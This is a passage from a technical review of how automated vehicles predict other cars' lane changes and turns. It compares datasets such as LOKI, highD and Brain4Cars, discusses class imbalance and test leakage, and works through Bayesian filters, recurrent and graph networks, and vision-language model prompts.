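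The two sets divide the manoeuvres differently. In EMT, a car leaving a motorway or a roundabout gets the label "merge right", the same as a car changing lanes to the right. Girase and colleagues count turning towards a motorway ramp as a turn. Pooling the two sets without relabelling the exits would teach a model to confuse merges with turns.

### Cameras in the cabin

The Brain4Cars dataset contains video from one camera facing the driver and another facing the road ahead. *Brain4Cars* (2016) describes ten drivers who covered 1,180 miles over two months. The dataset's classes are attractive because they include left and right lane changes, left and right turns, and driving straight. But every label refers to the car carrying the cameras, so the dataset can't be used to test predictions of what a target vehicle will do.

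### Which sets contain both manoeuvres

| Dataset | Place | Size | History and horizon | Lane changes and turns | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, motorway sites | California | 1.5 h, 9,206 vehicles | User's choice | Lane changes only | Users, by rule |
| highD | Near Cologne | 16.5 h, 110,000 vehicles | User's choice | Lane changes only | Its makers, by rule |
| exiD | Seven German motorway sites | About 16 h, 69,172 vehicles | User's choice, such as 1.8 s and 4 s | Lane changes, with merges and exits | Users, by rule |
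| inD | Aachen | 10 h, over 11,500 road users | User's choice | Turns, probably few lane changes | Users, by rule |
| INTERACTION | Four countries | Eleven places filmed by drone | 4 s in total | Both, mostly at different places | Lane-change and merge labels but no turn label, according to Fang and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 2 s and 6 s | Both | Nobody |
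| Waymo Open Motion | American cities | Over 100,000 segments of 20 s | 1 s and 8 s | Both | Nobody; Fu and colleagues labelled lane changes in one file |
| Argoverse 2 | Six American cities | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | 5 s and 6 s | Both | Nobody |
| LOKI | Tokyo | 644 scenes, about 2.3 h | 3 s and 5 s | Both | People, frame by frame |
| EMT | Abu Dhabi and Dubai | 57 min | 1 to 2 s and 1 s | Both, with exits counted as merges | People, frame by frame |
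| Brain4Cars | Two American states | 700 events | About 5 s of video before the manoeuvre | Both, for the car's own driver | People |

Motorway datasets probably contain almost no turns, and junction datasets few lane changes. If so, many published scores don't measure how often a classifier confuses turns with lane changes.

The highD dataset has no turn class, and the nearest thing in exiD is a car leaving by a ramp. NGSIM includes two city streets, in Los Angeles and Atlanta, where cars turn at traffic lights. However, Krajewski and colleagues set those streets aside as irrelevant to motorways, and Fang and colleagues list only lane classes for NGSIM. A lane-change score from any of these motorway recordings therefore doesn't measure how well a model predicts turns.

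The evidence on junctions is weaker. Bock and colleagues publish no manoeuvre counts for inD. Only one of its four sites has a main road with two lanes in each direction, and the others give drivers little chance to change lanes except into a turning lane. Lane changes are therefore probably rare, but someone would have to count them to confirm this.

Contrary to the expected pattern, INTERACTION contains many lane changes and many turns. The lane changes happen mostly at the two merging sections, and the turns mostly at the junctions and roundabouts. A classifier that receives map coordinates could therefore learn to recognise the site and rarely confuse the two manoeuvres, without learning to tell the movements themselves apart.

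LOKI and EMT label lane changes (or merges) separately from turns for target vehicles on real roads. So do the Impromptu VLA data and *TB-Bench*, described in earlier sections. Fang and colleagues also list VIENA2, a synthetic set of 15,000 sequences with all four path manoeuvres. Their table gives only LOKI's pedestrian classes, crossing and not crossing, so anyone relying on it would overlook one of the few suitable sets.

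### What the LOKI counts mean

Girase and colleagues publish the number of labels in each class. The table leaves out stopped and parked vehicles.

| Label | Count | Share | Time at 5 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving or other | 206,243 | 86.0% | 41,249 s |
| Turn left | 15,190 | 6.3% | 3,038 s |
| Turn right | 13,171 | 5.5% | 2,634 s |
| Lane change left | 2,120 | 0.9% | 424 s |
| Lane change right | 2,087 | 0.9% | 417 s |
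| Cut in to the right | 736 | 0.3% | 147 s |
| Cut in to the left | 347 | 0.1% | 69 s |

These are counts of frames. The motion labels for vehicles and pedestrians total 886,660, which matches the 886,000 boxes that Girase and colleagues report, so each road user has one label in each frame. The 4,207 lane-change labels cover 841 seconds, or only about 170 to 280 lane changes if each takes three to five seconds. If each turn takes four or five seconds, the turn labels cover about 1,100 to 1,400 turns. If a researcher reserved a fifth of the scenes for testing, the lane-change score would be based on perhaps 35 to 55 lane changes.

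The labels distinguish left lane changes from right ones, but Girase and colleagues merged them before training because there were so few. They also left cut-ins out of training and scoring, saying that these made up less than 0.01 per cent of the data and were hard to tell from turns and lane changes. In their own table, however, cut-ins are about 0.2 per cent of all vehicle labels. Cut-ins are still rare at that rate, but they give the planner less time than almost any other manoeuvre, so a score without them omits some of the most important cases.

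### The Brain4Cars discrepancy

*Brain4Cars* reports 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 examples of driving straight, but only part of this collection is public. Two later papers, *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues, 2019) and *Looking Inside Out* (Kung, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), list the same five numbers for the public part but assign them to different manoeuvres.

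| Class | Original | Tonutti and colleagues | Kung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change left | | 124 | 124 |
| Lane change right | | 58 | 123 |
| All lane changes | 274 | 182 | 247 |
| Turn left | | 123 | 58 |
| Turn right | | 55 | 55 |
| All turns | 131 | 178 | 113 |
| Straight | 295 | 234 | 234 |
| Total | 700 | 594 | 594 |

The list from Tonutti and colleagues must be wrong, because it gives 178 turns for a subset of the original data, which has only 131. The version from Kung and colleagues is consistent with a subset. It has 27 fewer lane changes, 18 fewer turns and 61 fewer straight examples than the original.

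The slip probably happened when someone copied the numbers in the order Kung and colleagues use (left lane change, left turn, right lane change, right turn) but listed both lane changes first. If the swap was only in the printed text, it didn't affect the results, but in the code it would have labelled 123 right lane changes as left turns.

Each paper's total has a discrepancy. Kung and colleagues write that 634 videos are public, but their counts add up to 594. Tonutti and colleagues still describe the set as having 700.

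### Rebalancing and its price

Given the LOKI counts, a model that labelled every moving vehicle "moving" would be right 86 per cent of the time but never predict a manoeuvre. Training pushes a model towards this because each example counts equally. To counter this, researchers repeat examples of the rare classes or give more weight to errors on them.

Girase and colleagues do both. They multiply each error by the inverse of its class's frequency. If the weights came from the raw counts, a mistake on a lane-change frame would count about 49 times as much as one on a "moving" frame. Mistakes on left and right turns, which remain separate classes, would count about 14 and 16 times as much.

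Fu and colleagues tested models without such a correction, varying the ratio of lane keeping to lane changing from 0.1 to 10 and testing each model on data with the same ratio. As lane keeping became more common, the models found a smaller share of the lane changes. Accuracy fell, then rose. Above a ratio of about three to one, accuracy followed the class ratio, as it would if the models nearly always predicted lane keeping.

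Rebalancing the data increases false alarms. With equal numbers of both classes, Fu and colleagues' model found 75 per cent of the lane changes in the test data and was right in 81 per cent of all cases, so it must have mistaken about 13 per cent of the lane keepers for lane changers. If cars are changing lanes in 2 per cent of moments, close to the share in LOKI, then among 1,000 moments the model would find 15 of the 20 lane changes and raise about 127 false alarms. An ego vehicle that braked for every false alarm would be very uncomfortable to ride in.

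The stated probabilities are too high for the same reason. If the cases within each class look the same in training and in traffic, a simple formula corrects them:

real odds = model's odds × (lane changes : other cases in traffic) ÷ (lane changes : other cases in training)

If a model trained on equal numbers of lane changes and other examples gives a lane change a probability of 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1. If only 2 in 100 cases on the road are lane changes, the corrected odds are 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08, which is a probability of 7.5 per cent. Training on balanced data can still help a model learn the rare class, but the test data should keep the natural mix.

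Rebalancing also affects whether a model predicts a lane change or a turn. LOKI has 6.7 turn labels for every lane-change label. When a car's movement fits both equally well, a model trained on the raw counts should give "turn" a probability of 87 per cent, while one trained on equal numbers of lane changes and turns should give each 50 per cent. A model trained on balanced data should therefore mistake fewer lane changes for turns but more turns for lane changes. Which training mix is better depends on how each mistake affects the ego vehicle's plan.

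Altering existing examples enlarges a dataset, but adds less information than the same number of new recordings would. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture* (2015) turns the 700 Brain4Cars events into 2,250, but they still come from the same ten drivers. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (Bonyani, Rahmanian and Jahangard, 2021) mirrors the images and swaps left and right in the labels. This doubles the examples of each turn, but traffic on a mirrored American street drives on the left, and a tight right turn becomes a tight left turn, which American drivers seldom make on a two-way street.

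### Keeping the test data separate

A test is meant to show how a model performs on traffic it was not trained on. If pieces of one drive end up in both the training set and the test set, which is called leakage, the model can score well by recognising that drive.

Cutting recordings into overlapping samples makes it likely that the same event will appear in both the training and test data. Fu and colleagues report that each 20-second Waymo segment becomes several nine-second scenarios that overlap by five seconds. Suppose a car changes lanes seven seconds into the segment, and the model predicts from the first second of each scenario. The lane change is then six seconds ahead in the scenario that starts at zero and two seconds ahead in the one that starts at four seconds. If one of these scenarios is used for training and the other for testing, the model is tested on an event it was trained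 on. Fu and colleagues divided their data at random and do not mention keeping overlapping scenarios together, so their scores may be too high.

The overlap can be far greater. Girase and colleagues cut a new eight-second sample every 0.2 seconds, so neighbouring samples share 7.8 seconds. This does no harm if all the samples from a scene go into the same set, either training or test, but splitting the samples at random would make the test nearly worthless.

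EMT comes with a split by video, with 15 videos for training and five for testing. Abdel Madjid and colleagues instead used *cross-validation* for their manoeuvre scores, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. They do not specify whether those parts kept the videos whole, and they recommend the split by video for testing how well a model generalises.

Leakage can also occur when the same driver appears in both the training and test sets. Tonutti and colleagues note that studies often shuffle the clips of all drivers before dividing them, which raises the score but makes the model likely to perform poorly on a new driver. They also ran a stricter test, holding out one driver at a time. Bonyani and colleagues report 98.9 per cent accuracy on Brain4Cars but don't describe a split by driver. Their test set had 91 clips, so the figure corresponds to one mistake, and the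 drivers in those clips probably also appeared in the training set.

When the data comes from fixed cameras, a model can learn that cars in a certain spot nearly always turn right. This helps on test data from the same junction, even if every car is new. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* avoids the problem by taking all 35,398 of its exiD test samples from a site that it did not use for training. In a set with only four sites, such as inD, holding one out leaves just three for training, but it is the only way to check that the model has learned to recognise a turn and has not just memorised the junction.

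Researchers should split the data by site or by drive before cutting it into samples and rebalancing the training set. If they duplicate the rare lane changes before the split, copies of the same event can end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score most for the class with the fewest real examples.

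## Predicting the class from motion history

A classifier takes a few seconds of a target vehicle's motion, usually with the motion of the cars around it, and returns a probability for each class. Most published classifiers predict lane changes on motorways, where the largest datasets come from. The same methods could output turn or speed classes, but the scores below don't cover these.

### What each input reveals

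| Input | What it reveals | How early | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the lane | The car is leaving its lane | Some time after the movement starts | Drifting, or passing a cyclist |
| Sideways speed | The car is starting to move over | Soon after the movement starts | Drifting, tracking errors |
| Heading relative to the lane | A turn, once the angle is large | Partway through the manoeuvre | A slow lane change |
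| Speed and acceleration | The speed class, and perhaps a coming turn | Several seconds before a turn | Braking for a queue or a red light |
| Gaps and relative speeds | A reason to brake or change lanes, and the room to do it | Before any sideways movement | A driver content to stay behind |
| Map | Which manoeuvres are possible | As soon as the car's lane is known | Every permitted manoeuvre |
| Turn signal | The side the driver means to move to | Often before the movement, sometimes never | A turn and a lane change to the same side |

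Sideways speed reveals a lane change sooner than position does. In the earlier example, the car exceeds a sideways speed of 0.34 m/s after 0.3 seconds, but takes 0.6 seconds to get 0.2 m from the lane centre. However, speed is harder to measure. If a tracker computes it from two positions 0.1 seconds apart, a 5 cm error in one of them puts the speed off by 0.5 m/s. Smoothing removes much of this error, but it also delays the evidence of a lane change.

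Braking is often a useful clue that a driver is about to turn. A car approaching a side street at 50 km/h may have to slow to about 18 km/h to get round the corner. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the braking starts about 4.5 seconds and 42 metres before the turn, while the car is still pointing straight ahead.

The gap to the vehicle ahead can show a motive for changing lanes even earlier. A driver 20 metres behind a slower car, and closing at 5 m/s, has less than four seconds to slow down or move over. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, recorded 8,667 lane changes by 16 commuters in Virginia and attributed 37 per cent of them to a slow vehicle ahead. Of those, 92 per cent began with a move to the left. The other 63 per cent of lane changes had motives that the gap ahead doesn't show, such as returning to the preferred lane or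 preparing to leave the road.

A map helps with some of these by showing, for example, that an exit is coming up or that the car has no lane to its left. Stiller (2013) describes a right-turn predictor that gives each route on a digital map a prior probability, then adjusts it using the indicator, the speed and the direction of the driver's gaze. An ego vehicle could observe a target vehicle's indicator and speed, but not its driver's gaze.

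### How often drivers signal

Papers on lane-change prediction often report that drivers signal in only 66 per cent of lane changes. They cite a 2008 conference paper by Berndt, Emmert and Dietmayer, which presents a method for recognising drivers' intentions with hidden Markov models rather than a survey of signalling. The figure usually appears without any mention of which drivers or roads it describes.

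Direct counts of turn-signal use vary widely. Lee and colleagues found that drivers signalled in 44 per cent of lane changes (48 per cent of those to the left and 35 per cent of those to the right). Rates for individual drivers ranged from 0 to 92 per cent. The researchers chose their sample of 500 lane changes mainly from the more urgent and severe ones, so these figures may not represent ordinary driving.

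Jokhio and four co-authors (2023) found that drivers on motorways around Gothenburg signalled before starting about 60 per cent of lane changes, and only after starting another 33 per cent. The signalling rate is therefore about 60 or 93 per cent, depending on whether late signals count.

Drivers also signal less often when they have not planned a lane change. In a study of 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes around Washington, DC, the US road-safety agency NHTSA reports that drivers signalled in 85 per cent of planned left lane changes but only 24 per cent of unplanned ones. Signals are least common in the sudden manoeuvres that leave an ego vehicle the least time to react.

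Drivers seem to signal turns more often than lane changes. *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012) describes a roadside count of 12,000 vehicles in situations where an observer thought a signal was needed. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, drivers did not signal in 48 per cent of the lane changes and 25 per cent of the turns.

*Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015), a study of 108 drivers, found that drivers were about five times as likely to signal a turn on larger surface roads as on local roads. The study modelled odds, so this probably means five times the odds. If drivers signalled half their turns on local roads, they would signal about 83 per cent on the larger ones.

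A missing signal is therefore only weak evidence that a driver will stay in lane. Suppose a lane change has a probability of 10 per cent, 60 per cent of drivers signal beforehand, and almost nobody signals without a reason. Seeing no signal then lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. An active signal is much stronger evidence of a manoeuvre, but it doesn't distinguish a right lane change from a right turn. The highD data contain no signals, so the highD scores below were obtained without them.

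### A recursive Bayesian filter

A *recursive Bayesian filter* keeps a probability for each class and revises it whenever a new measurement arrives. Each revision has two steps:

predict: predicted(c) = Σ over c′ of P(c now | c′ before) × previous(c′)

update: new(c) = P(measurement | c) × predicted(c) / Z

The predict step allows for a change of class since the last measurement. The update step multiplies each predicted probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting this measurement if that class is correct. Z is the sum of these products over all classes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

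To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the slowing, drifting car from the first section has only three possible classes: straight, lane change left, and turn right after swinging wide. All the probabilities here are invented. The filter starts with 0.90 for straight, 0.06 for the lane change and 0.04 for the turn. Between measurements, the car stays in its class with probability 0.90 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.05.

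In the first predict step, the probability of a lane change is 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.101. The first term comes from the previous probability of a lane change and the second from the other two classes. The tracker then detects a drift to the left, which has a likelihood of 0.60 for a lane change. Multiplying 0.101 by 0.60 gives 0.0606. The corresponding products for straight and turn are 0.0408 and 0.0252. Dividing 0.0606 by the sum of all three products gives an updated lane-change probability of 0.479.

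| New measurement | Class | Predicted | Likelihood | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to the left | Straight | 0.815 | 0.05 | 0.322 |
| | Lane change left | 0.101 | 0.60 | 0.479 |
| | Turn right | 0.084 | 0.30 | 0.199 |
| Hard braking | Straight | 0.324 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| | Lane change left | 0.457 | 0.15 | 0.353 |
| | Turn right | 0.219 | 0.50 | 0.564 |
| Heading swings right | Straight | 0.121 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
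| | Lane change left | 0.350 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| | Turn right | 0.529 | 0.60 | 0.961 |

A program that passed on only the most likely class would report a lane change after the first measurement and a turn after the second. The full probabilities show that the turn was already a serious possibility after the first measurement.

In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) tested a filter of this kind on highD. It classifies each car as keeping its lane, changing left or changing right, and the true class depends on whether the car changes lanes within the next 1 to 6 seconds. They took the transition probabilities from the data.

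The likelihoods are harder to obtain because each measurement is a list of numbers, 16 in most experiments: the target's speed and acceleration in both directions, plus the gap and relative speed to each of six neighbours. Kılınç and colleagues tried fitting a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped curves, to the measurements in each class. They also tried training *gradient-boosted trees*, many small decision trees whose scores add up, to estimate the probability of each class from the measurement. Dividing that estimate by the class's share of the training data gives a number proportional to the likelihood and keeps the class frequencies from distorting the result.

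The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. For comparison, Kılınç and colleagues took the scores of a transformer, a network based on attention, from another group's paper.

| Horizon | Filter with Gaussian mixture | Filter with boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1 | 99.5 | – |
| 2 s | 98.0 | 99.2 | – |
| 3 s | 96.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 s | 91.7 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 s | 80.0 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
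| 6 s | 80.6 | 89.2 | 83.9 |

The test sets probably differ, so the two- or three-point lead of the boosted trees at three and four seconds means little. Lane changes also make up half of the test cases, far more than in normal traffic. At four seconds, the tree version detected about 93 per cent of the lane changes and raised a false alarm in 1.7 per cent of the lane-keeping cases. At those rates, if a lane change were coming in 2.4 per cent of moments, it would give about 22 correct warnings and 17 false ones per 1,000 moments.

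The filter improves the stability of the predictions more than their accuracy. Boosted trees that received several frames at once, without a filter, were about as accurate, but their predicted class flipped more often. The filter cut these flips by roughly a third. This helps the planner because a prediction that alternates between "keep" and "lane change" could make the ego vehicle repeatedly brake and release.

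Kılınç and colleagues also deleted data on neighbouring cars to simulate lorries blocking them from view. When 80 per cent of these data were missing and the gaps were filled with the last known values, the tree version's average score across the three classes fell only from 94.5 to 94.1 per cent. The Gaussian mixture, which handles many inputs poorly, improved from 89.8 to 92.2 per cent. At a four-second horizon on these roads, most of the accuracy seems to come from the target's own motion.

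The filter treats every measurement as independent evidence, but at 25 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If ten of them each favour a lane change by 2 to 1, multiplying those ratios gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, although together the frames may provide little more evidence than one frame. The predict step limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption holds only approximately. They reduced the average calibration error from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points by correcting the tree version's lane-change probabilities against separate data.

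### Recurrent and attention networks

The filter reduces the past to one probability per class. A *recurrent network* instead carries forward a longer list of numbers, and training determines what they represent. The most common kind in this field is the LSTM (long short-term memory). At each frame it computes

memory = f × old memory + i × new candidate

output = o × tanh(memory)

The network calculates the factors f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, from the current measurement and its previous output. Factor f sets how much old memory to keep, i sets how much new information to add, and o sets how much to pass on. In principle, a brief sideways movement two seconds ago can therefore affect the present prediction.

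*Attention* gives each frame a learned weight and takes a weighted average, so a few informative frames can count for more than a long stretch of steady driving. Transformers use attention throughout, while other networks add it on top of an LSTM.

The last layer gives each class a score z, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

Scores of 2 for straight, 1 for a lane change and 0 for a turn become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the *weighted cross-entropy*, which for each example is −w × ln p, where p is the probability given to the true class and w is that class's weight. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses

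w = √(N / (K × n))

where N is the number of examples, K the number of classes and n the number of examples in the class. With 29 lane-keeping examples for each left and each right lane change, the weights are about 0.6 for keeping the lane and 3.2 for a change. If the true class in the softmax example is a lane change, the loss is 3.2 × 1.41, or about 4.5. If it is straight, the loss is only about 0.24. Without the square root, the lane-change weight would be 29 times the lane-keeping weight instead of about five times, and the network would probably raise more false alarms.

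The study calls its approach "physics-informed" because its inputs include quantities such as time to collision, and because its tree models are constrained so that, for example, more safe gaps can't lower the probability of a lane change. It compares LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, with a two-layer LSTM that has attention and a softmax output. The test roads were different from the training roads. The table gives accuracy and then macro F1 (the average of the three classes' F1 scores), both in per cent.

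| Data | Horizon | LightGBM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 1 s | 99.8 / 93.6 | 99.7 / 91.6 |
| highD | 2 s | 99.5 / 91.3 | 99.3 / 88.5 |
| highD | 3 s | 99.1 / 87.6 | 98.8 / 84.3 |
| exiD | 1 s | 96.1 / 90.0 | 87.0 / 77.0 |
| exiD | 2 s | 89.5 / 83.4 | 77.4 / 72.3 |
| exiD | 3 s | 81.2 / 78.2 | 70.6 / 68.8 |

The abstract gives 88.7 instead of 90.0 for LightGBM on exiD at one second, but the three class scores average 90.0. The accuracy on highD is less impressive than it looks because, at a one-second horizon, lane keeping can outnumber each kind of lane change by 250 to 1. A program that always predicted "no change" would then be right 99.2 per cent of the time. The macro F1 is more informative. It falls as the horizon lengthens in every case, and it is lower around the motorway ramps of exiD.

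Two of the study's features look physically doubtful. The study defines a gap as safe only if it exceeds the average gap during lane changes by two standard deviations, which is at least 150 metres with the averages and spreads reported for highD. Lee and colleagues found that 95 per cent of their drivers were comfortable starting a lane change with about 12 metres (40 feet) to the nearest vehicle. The "closing gap time" divides distance by the absolute difference in speed, so a car pulling away gets the same value as one approaching equally fast. The trees also receive the raw distances and speeds, which may make up for both problems.

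LightGBM's lead is weak evidence against recurrent networks in general, because the LSTM is small and the hand-made inputs already summarise recent motion through averages and extremes. Recurrent networks can also perform worse when training examples are scarce. In *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron*, Shou, Wang and colleagues (2020) had only 521 left lane changes for training and validation. Their recurrent network reached an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a small network without memory.

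### Predicting all the vehicles together

A classifier that handles each vehicle separately can predict that two vehicles will move into the same gap. A *graph network* reduces this risk by predicting the movements of all the vehicles in a scene together. It represents each vehicle as a node and connects vehicles that may affect one another.

In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, a scene has up to six vehicles. The network connects two of them if they are in the same or adjacent lanes and less than 100 metres apart. Each connection carries the gap, sideways offset, relative speeds and an approximate time to collision. For every vehicle i, the network calculates a weight α for each connected vehicle j, again with a softmax, and computes

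new state of i = ReLU(A × state of i + Σ over j of α_ij × B × [state of j, connection from j to i])

A and B are matrices learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network does this three times for each frame, so the effect of a braking lorry can reach a car that is not directly connected to it. Attention then combines the 30 frames of a three-second history, and a softmax gives each vehicle probabilities for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right.

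The network also predicts a four-second trajectory for each vehicle. Training penalises it whenever two predicted positions come within two metres of each other. In tests on the I-80 motorway recordings from NGSIM, 8.7 per cent of its predicted scenes broke this limit, compared with 10.9 per cent for the next best method. The limit is lenient. If the positions refer to the same point on each car, two cars 4.5 metres long would overlap when one was three metres behind the other, but they would not break the limit.

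The network classified 90.1 per cent of vehicles correctly on I-80 and 91.0 per cent on US-101, the other NGSIM motorway. The best competing method reached 87.2 and 88.0 per cent, and an LSTM reached 74.5 and 75.7 per cent. On highD, the network's F1 score for left lane changes rose from 91.2 per cent three seconds before the change to 97.9 per cent immediately before it. These times are counted back from the moment the car's recorded lane changes, by which point the car has usually been moving sideways for a while. The lane-keeping scenes come from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change, which excludes many of the ambiguous moments that an automated vehicle would meet in traffic.

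The study started with a model that used only the target's own motion, then added one component at a time. The first model's F1 score, averaged over both NGSIM roads, was 61.8 per cent. Adding the neighbours raised it to 67.7, adding the graph and the details on its connections raised it to 80.2, and adding attention raised it to 85.7. Neighbours therefore seem much more important here than in the highD results of Kılınç and colleagues. Dense traffic and noisy tracks in NGSIM may explain part of the difference, though the starting model may also have been weak.

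Measurement errors and computing time could limit the network's use in a car. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the measured distances (metres), speeds (m/s) and accelerations (m/s²) reduced accuracy on I-80 from 90.1 to 77.3 per cent. The network took 168 milliseconds per scene on a data-centre processor, excluding the time to prepare the scene, while the recordings supply a new frame every 100 milliseconds. The filter with boosted trees took about 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop.

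### Early and late evidence

Once a car is moving sideways, even a simple rule does well. Kılınç and colleagues tested one that predicts a lane change whenever the sideways speed exceeds a threshold. It was the least accurate of their methods at all horizons of three seconds or more, but not at one or two seconds. Data on neighbouring cars helped the boosted trees most at the longer horizons.

Shou and colleagues' classifier uses the gaps and relative speeds between the target, the car ahead and two cars in the left lane, along with the target's lane number, but no sideways motion. On I-80 it predicted 62 per cent of left lane changes, on average 6.35 seconds in advance. Extending each positive prediction by a few seconds raised these figures to 75 per cent and 8.05 seconds.

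But the two versions gave many false alarms, predicting a lane change in 32 and 46 per cent of the moments when none was coming. These false alarms also make the warning times look better than they are, because Shou and colleagues measure each warning time from the start of an unbroken run of positive predictions. A program that always predicted a lane change would catch every one and have the longest warning time.

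The likelihood ratio, which is the share of lane changes found divided by the share of false alarms, gives a common measure for comparing the two kinds of evidence. For the 75 per cent version it is 0.75/0.46, or about 1.6, so an alarm raises a 5 per cent probability of a lane change to about 8 per cent. For the boosted trees at a four-second horizon, the ratio is about 54, and an alarm raises the same 5 per cent to 74 per cent. The comparison is rough because the datasets and definitions differ, but the gap is very large.

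Early evidence can still be useful if the response to it causes little disruption. An ego vehicle might put off overtaking at a probability of 8 per cent, but it shouldn't brake hard. A Bayesian filter could also use the gaps to adjust its transition probabilities, making a left lane change more likely when the target is stuck behind a lorry and the left lane is clear. The filter that Kılınç and colleagues tested uses the same transition probabilities in all traffic, so this is an obvious improvement to try.

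### Whether to predict a class at all

Some researchers would skip the classes and predict trajectories directly, or train an end-to-end network that goes from camera images to the ego vehicle's own path. Their main argument, mentioned in the first section, is that a class label leaves out when and how sharply the other car will move. Software can still work out the class from a predicted trajectory and a lane map. An end-to-end network could also use details that never reach the tracker's output, such as the angle of the target's front wheels.

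The case for predicting classes is clearest when a driver has two distinct options. Suppose a car is equally likely to stay in its lane or move 3.5 metres to the left. A network trained to minimise squared error on a single trajectory does best by predicting the average, 1.75 metres to the left. That puts the car on the lane marking, where it is unlikely to stay. Separate classes keep the two options apart, and an engineer can check them against a recording. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* adds that a trajectory alone doesn't identify the car's manoeuvre.

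But direct prediction can also keep the options separate. MultiPath, a trajectory predictor that the same study reviews, produces several candidate futures. The graph network predicts a trajectory for each class, but its final output is an average of them weighted by the class probabilities, so an even split between staying and moving left again puts the car on the lane marking.

The measured trajectory errors don't show whether predicting manoeuvre classes makes trajectory predictions more accurate. On I-80, the graph network's error at four seconds was 1.34 metres, compared with 2.14 metres for GRIP++, a graph method that predicts trajectories without manoeuvre classes. But Dual Transformer, which predicts both the manoeuvre and the trajectory, had an error of 5.78 metres, worse than the 4.98 metres from assuming constant velocity. On highD at two seconds, GRIP++ and the graph network had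 nearly equal errors of 0.78 and 0.79 metres.

Some evidence suggests that learning the classes helps the network predict trajectories. When the study varied the weight of the class loss in training, the setting that gave the best class scores also brought the trajectory error close to its lowest. However, the experiment with one label per frame, described earlier, suggests that a single label over several seconds is too coarse to describe the motion. Both findings favour giving the planner a probability and a separate trajectory for each class, without averaging the trajectories. Testing whether the classes themselves help would require training the same network with and without them, then comparing the trajectory errors and the resulting plans.

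## Asking a vision-language model for the two labels

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, which take columns of numbers, a vision-language model takes images and a written question. It answers in text, with a line such as "STOP, STRAIGHT" for each object in view. Its general training may help where a motion history is uninformative. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a truck carrying traffic cones, which an ordinary driving network may mistake for a roadblock and brake for.

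### What the question contains

In Chi and colleagues' dataset, the question about other objects comes with a front-camera image. The question lists the permitted labels, then describes each object on its own line, for example a truck "39 meters ahead, 2 meters to the right, speed of 4 m/s", and then gives an example of a correctly formatted answer. The correct answer for this truck is "DECELERATE, STRAIGHT".

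The question gives only one position and one speed for each object, so the text doesn't show whether the truck is already braking or drifting sideways. The question about the ego vehicle's own trajectory, however, includes its past positions, speeds and accelerations. Chi and colleagues could have supplied at least the past positions of any vehicle that the source dataset tracks.

The numbers are also coarse. When rounded to the nearest metre, "2 meters to the right" can mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. If the ego vehicle is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, the marking to its right is 1.75 metres away, so the truck's centre could be on either side of the marking.

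Even the speed is ambiguous. In this Argoverse 2 sample, the question describes the speed as relative to the ego vehicle, which is driving at 4 m/s. The number has no sign, so the truck could be standing still or driving at 8 m/s. The samples from nuScenes and Waymo don't describe the speed as relative, so a model trained on all three has to handle both meanings.

The image has to make up for all this, but distant cars are small in it. If the camera covers 70 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away fills about 3 per cent of the image's width. Jiang and colleagues shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the car is about seven pixels wide. Chi and colleagues' settings seem to allow about 260,000 pixels per image, which would make the car roughly 22 pixels wide. An indicator would cover one or two pixels at best, and a single image may capture it between flashes.

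A front camera also misses the cars beside and behind the ego vehicle, including the car at the rear of a gap that the ego vehicle may merge into. Jiang and colleagues use six cameras around the car, which raised accuracy on the ego vehicle's own decisions from 64.9 per cent with the front camera alone to 71.2 per cent.

### From Senna to Senna-2

Senna, a 2024 system by Jiang and colleagues, set the pattern for these questions. An automatic pipeline turned recorded drives into questions and answers, including one about what other vehicles would do. In their example, a car is about 30 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, and the answer is "Keep, Straight". They trained the model on 800,000 three-second clips and tested it on another 200,000. But they published manoeuvre scores only for the ego vehicle's decisions, so Senna's accuracy on other vehicles is unknown.

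Some indirect evidence suggests that the question about other vehicles is useful. Jiang and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out one type of question each time. Accuracy on the ego vehicle's decisions fell from 71.2 per cent to between 67.9 and 68.7 per cent when they left out the questions about other vehicles' intentions, about pedestrians and cyclists, or about the reasons for a plan. Because the three losses are so similar, the model may simply benefit from more training on driving scenes, regardless of the type of question.

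In 2025, Chi and colleagues reused Senna's question types, gave lane changes their own labels, and published a score for other objects. In 2026, Song and colleagues dropped the question about other road users from Senna-2. Their vision-language model receives one front image, the ego vehicle's speed and a navigation command, and it chooses labels only for the ego vehicle. A separate network handles the other road users.
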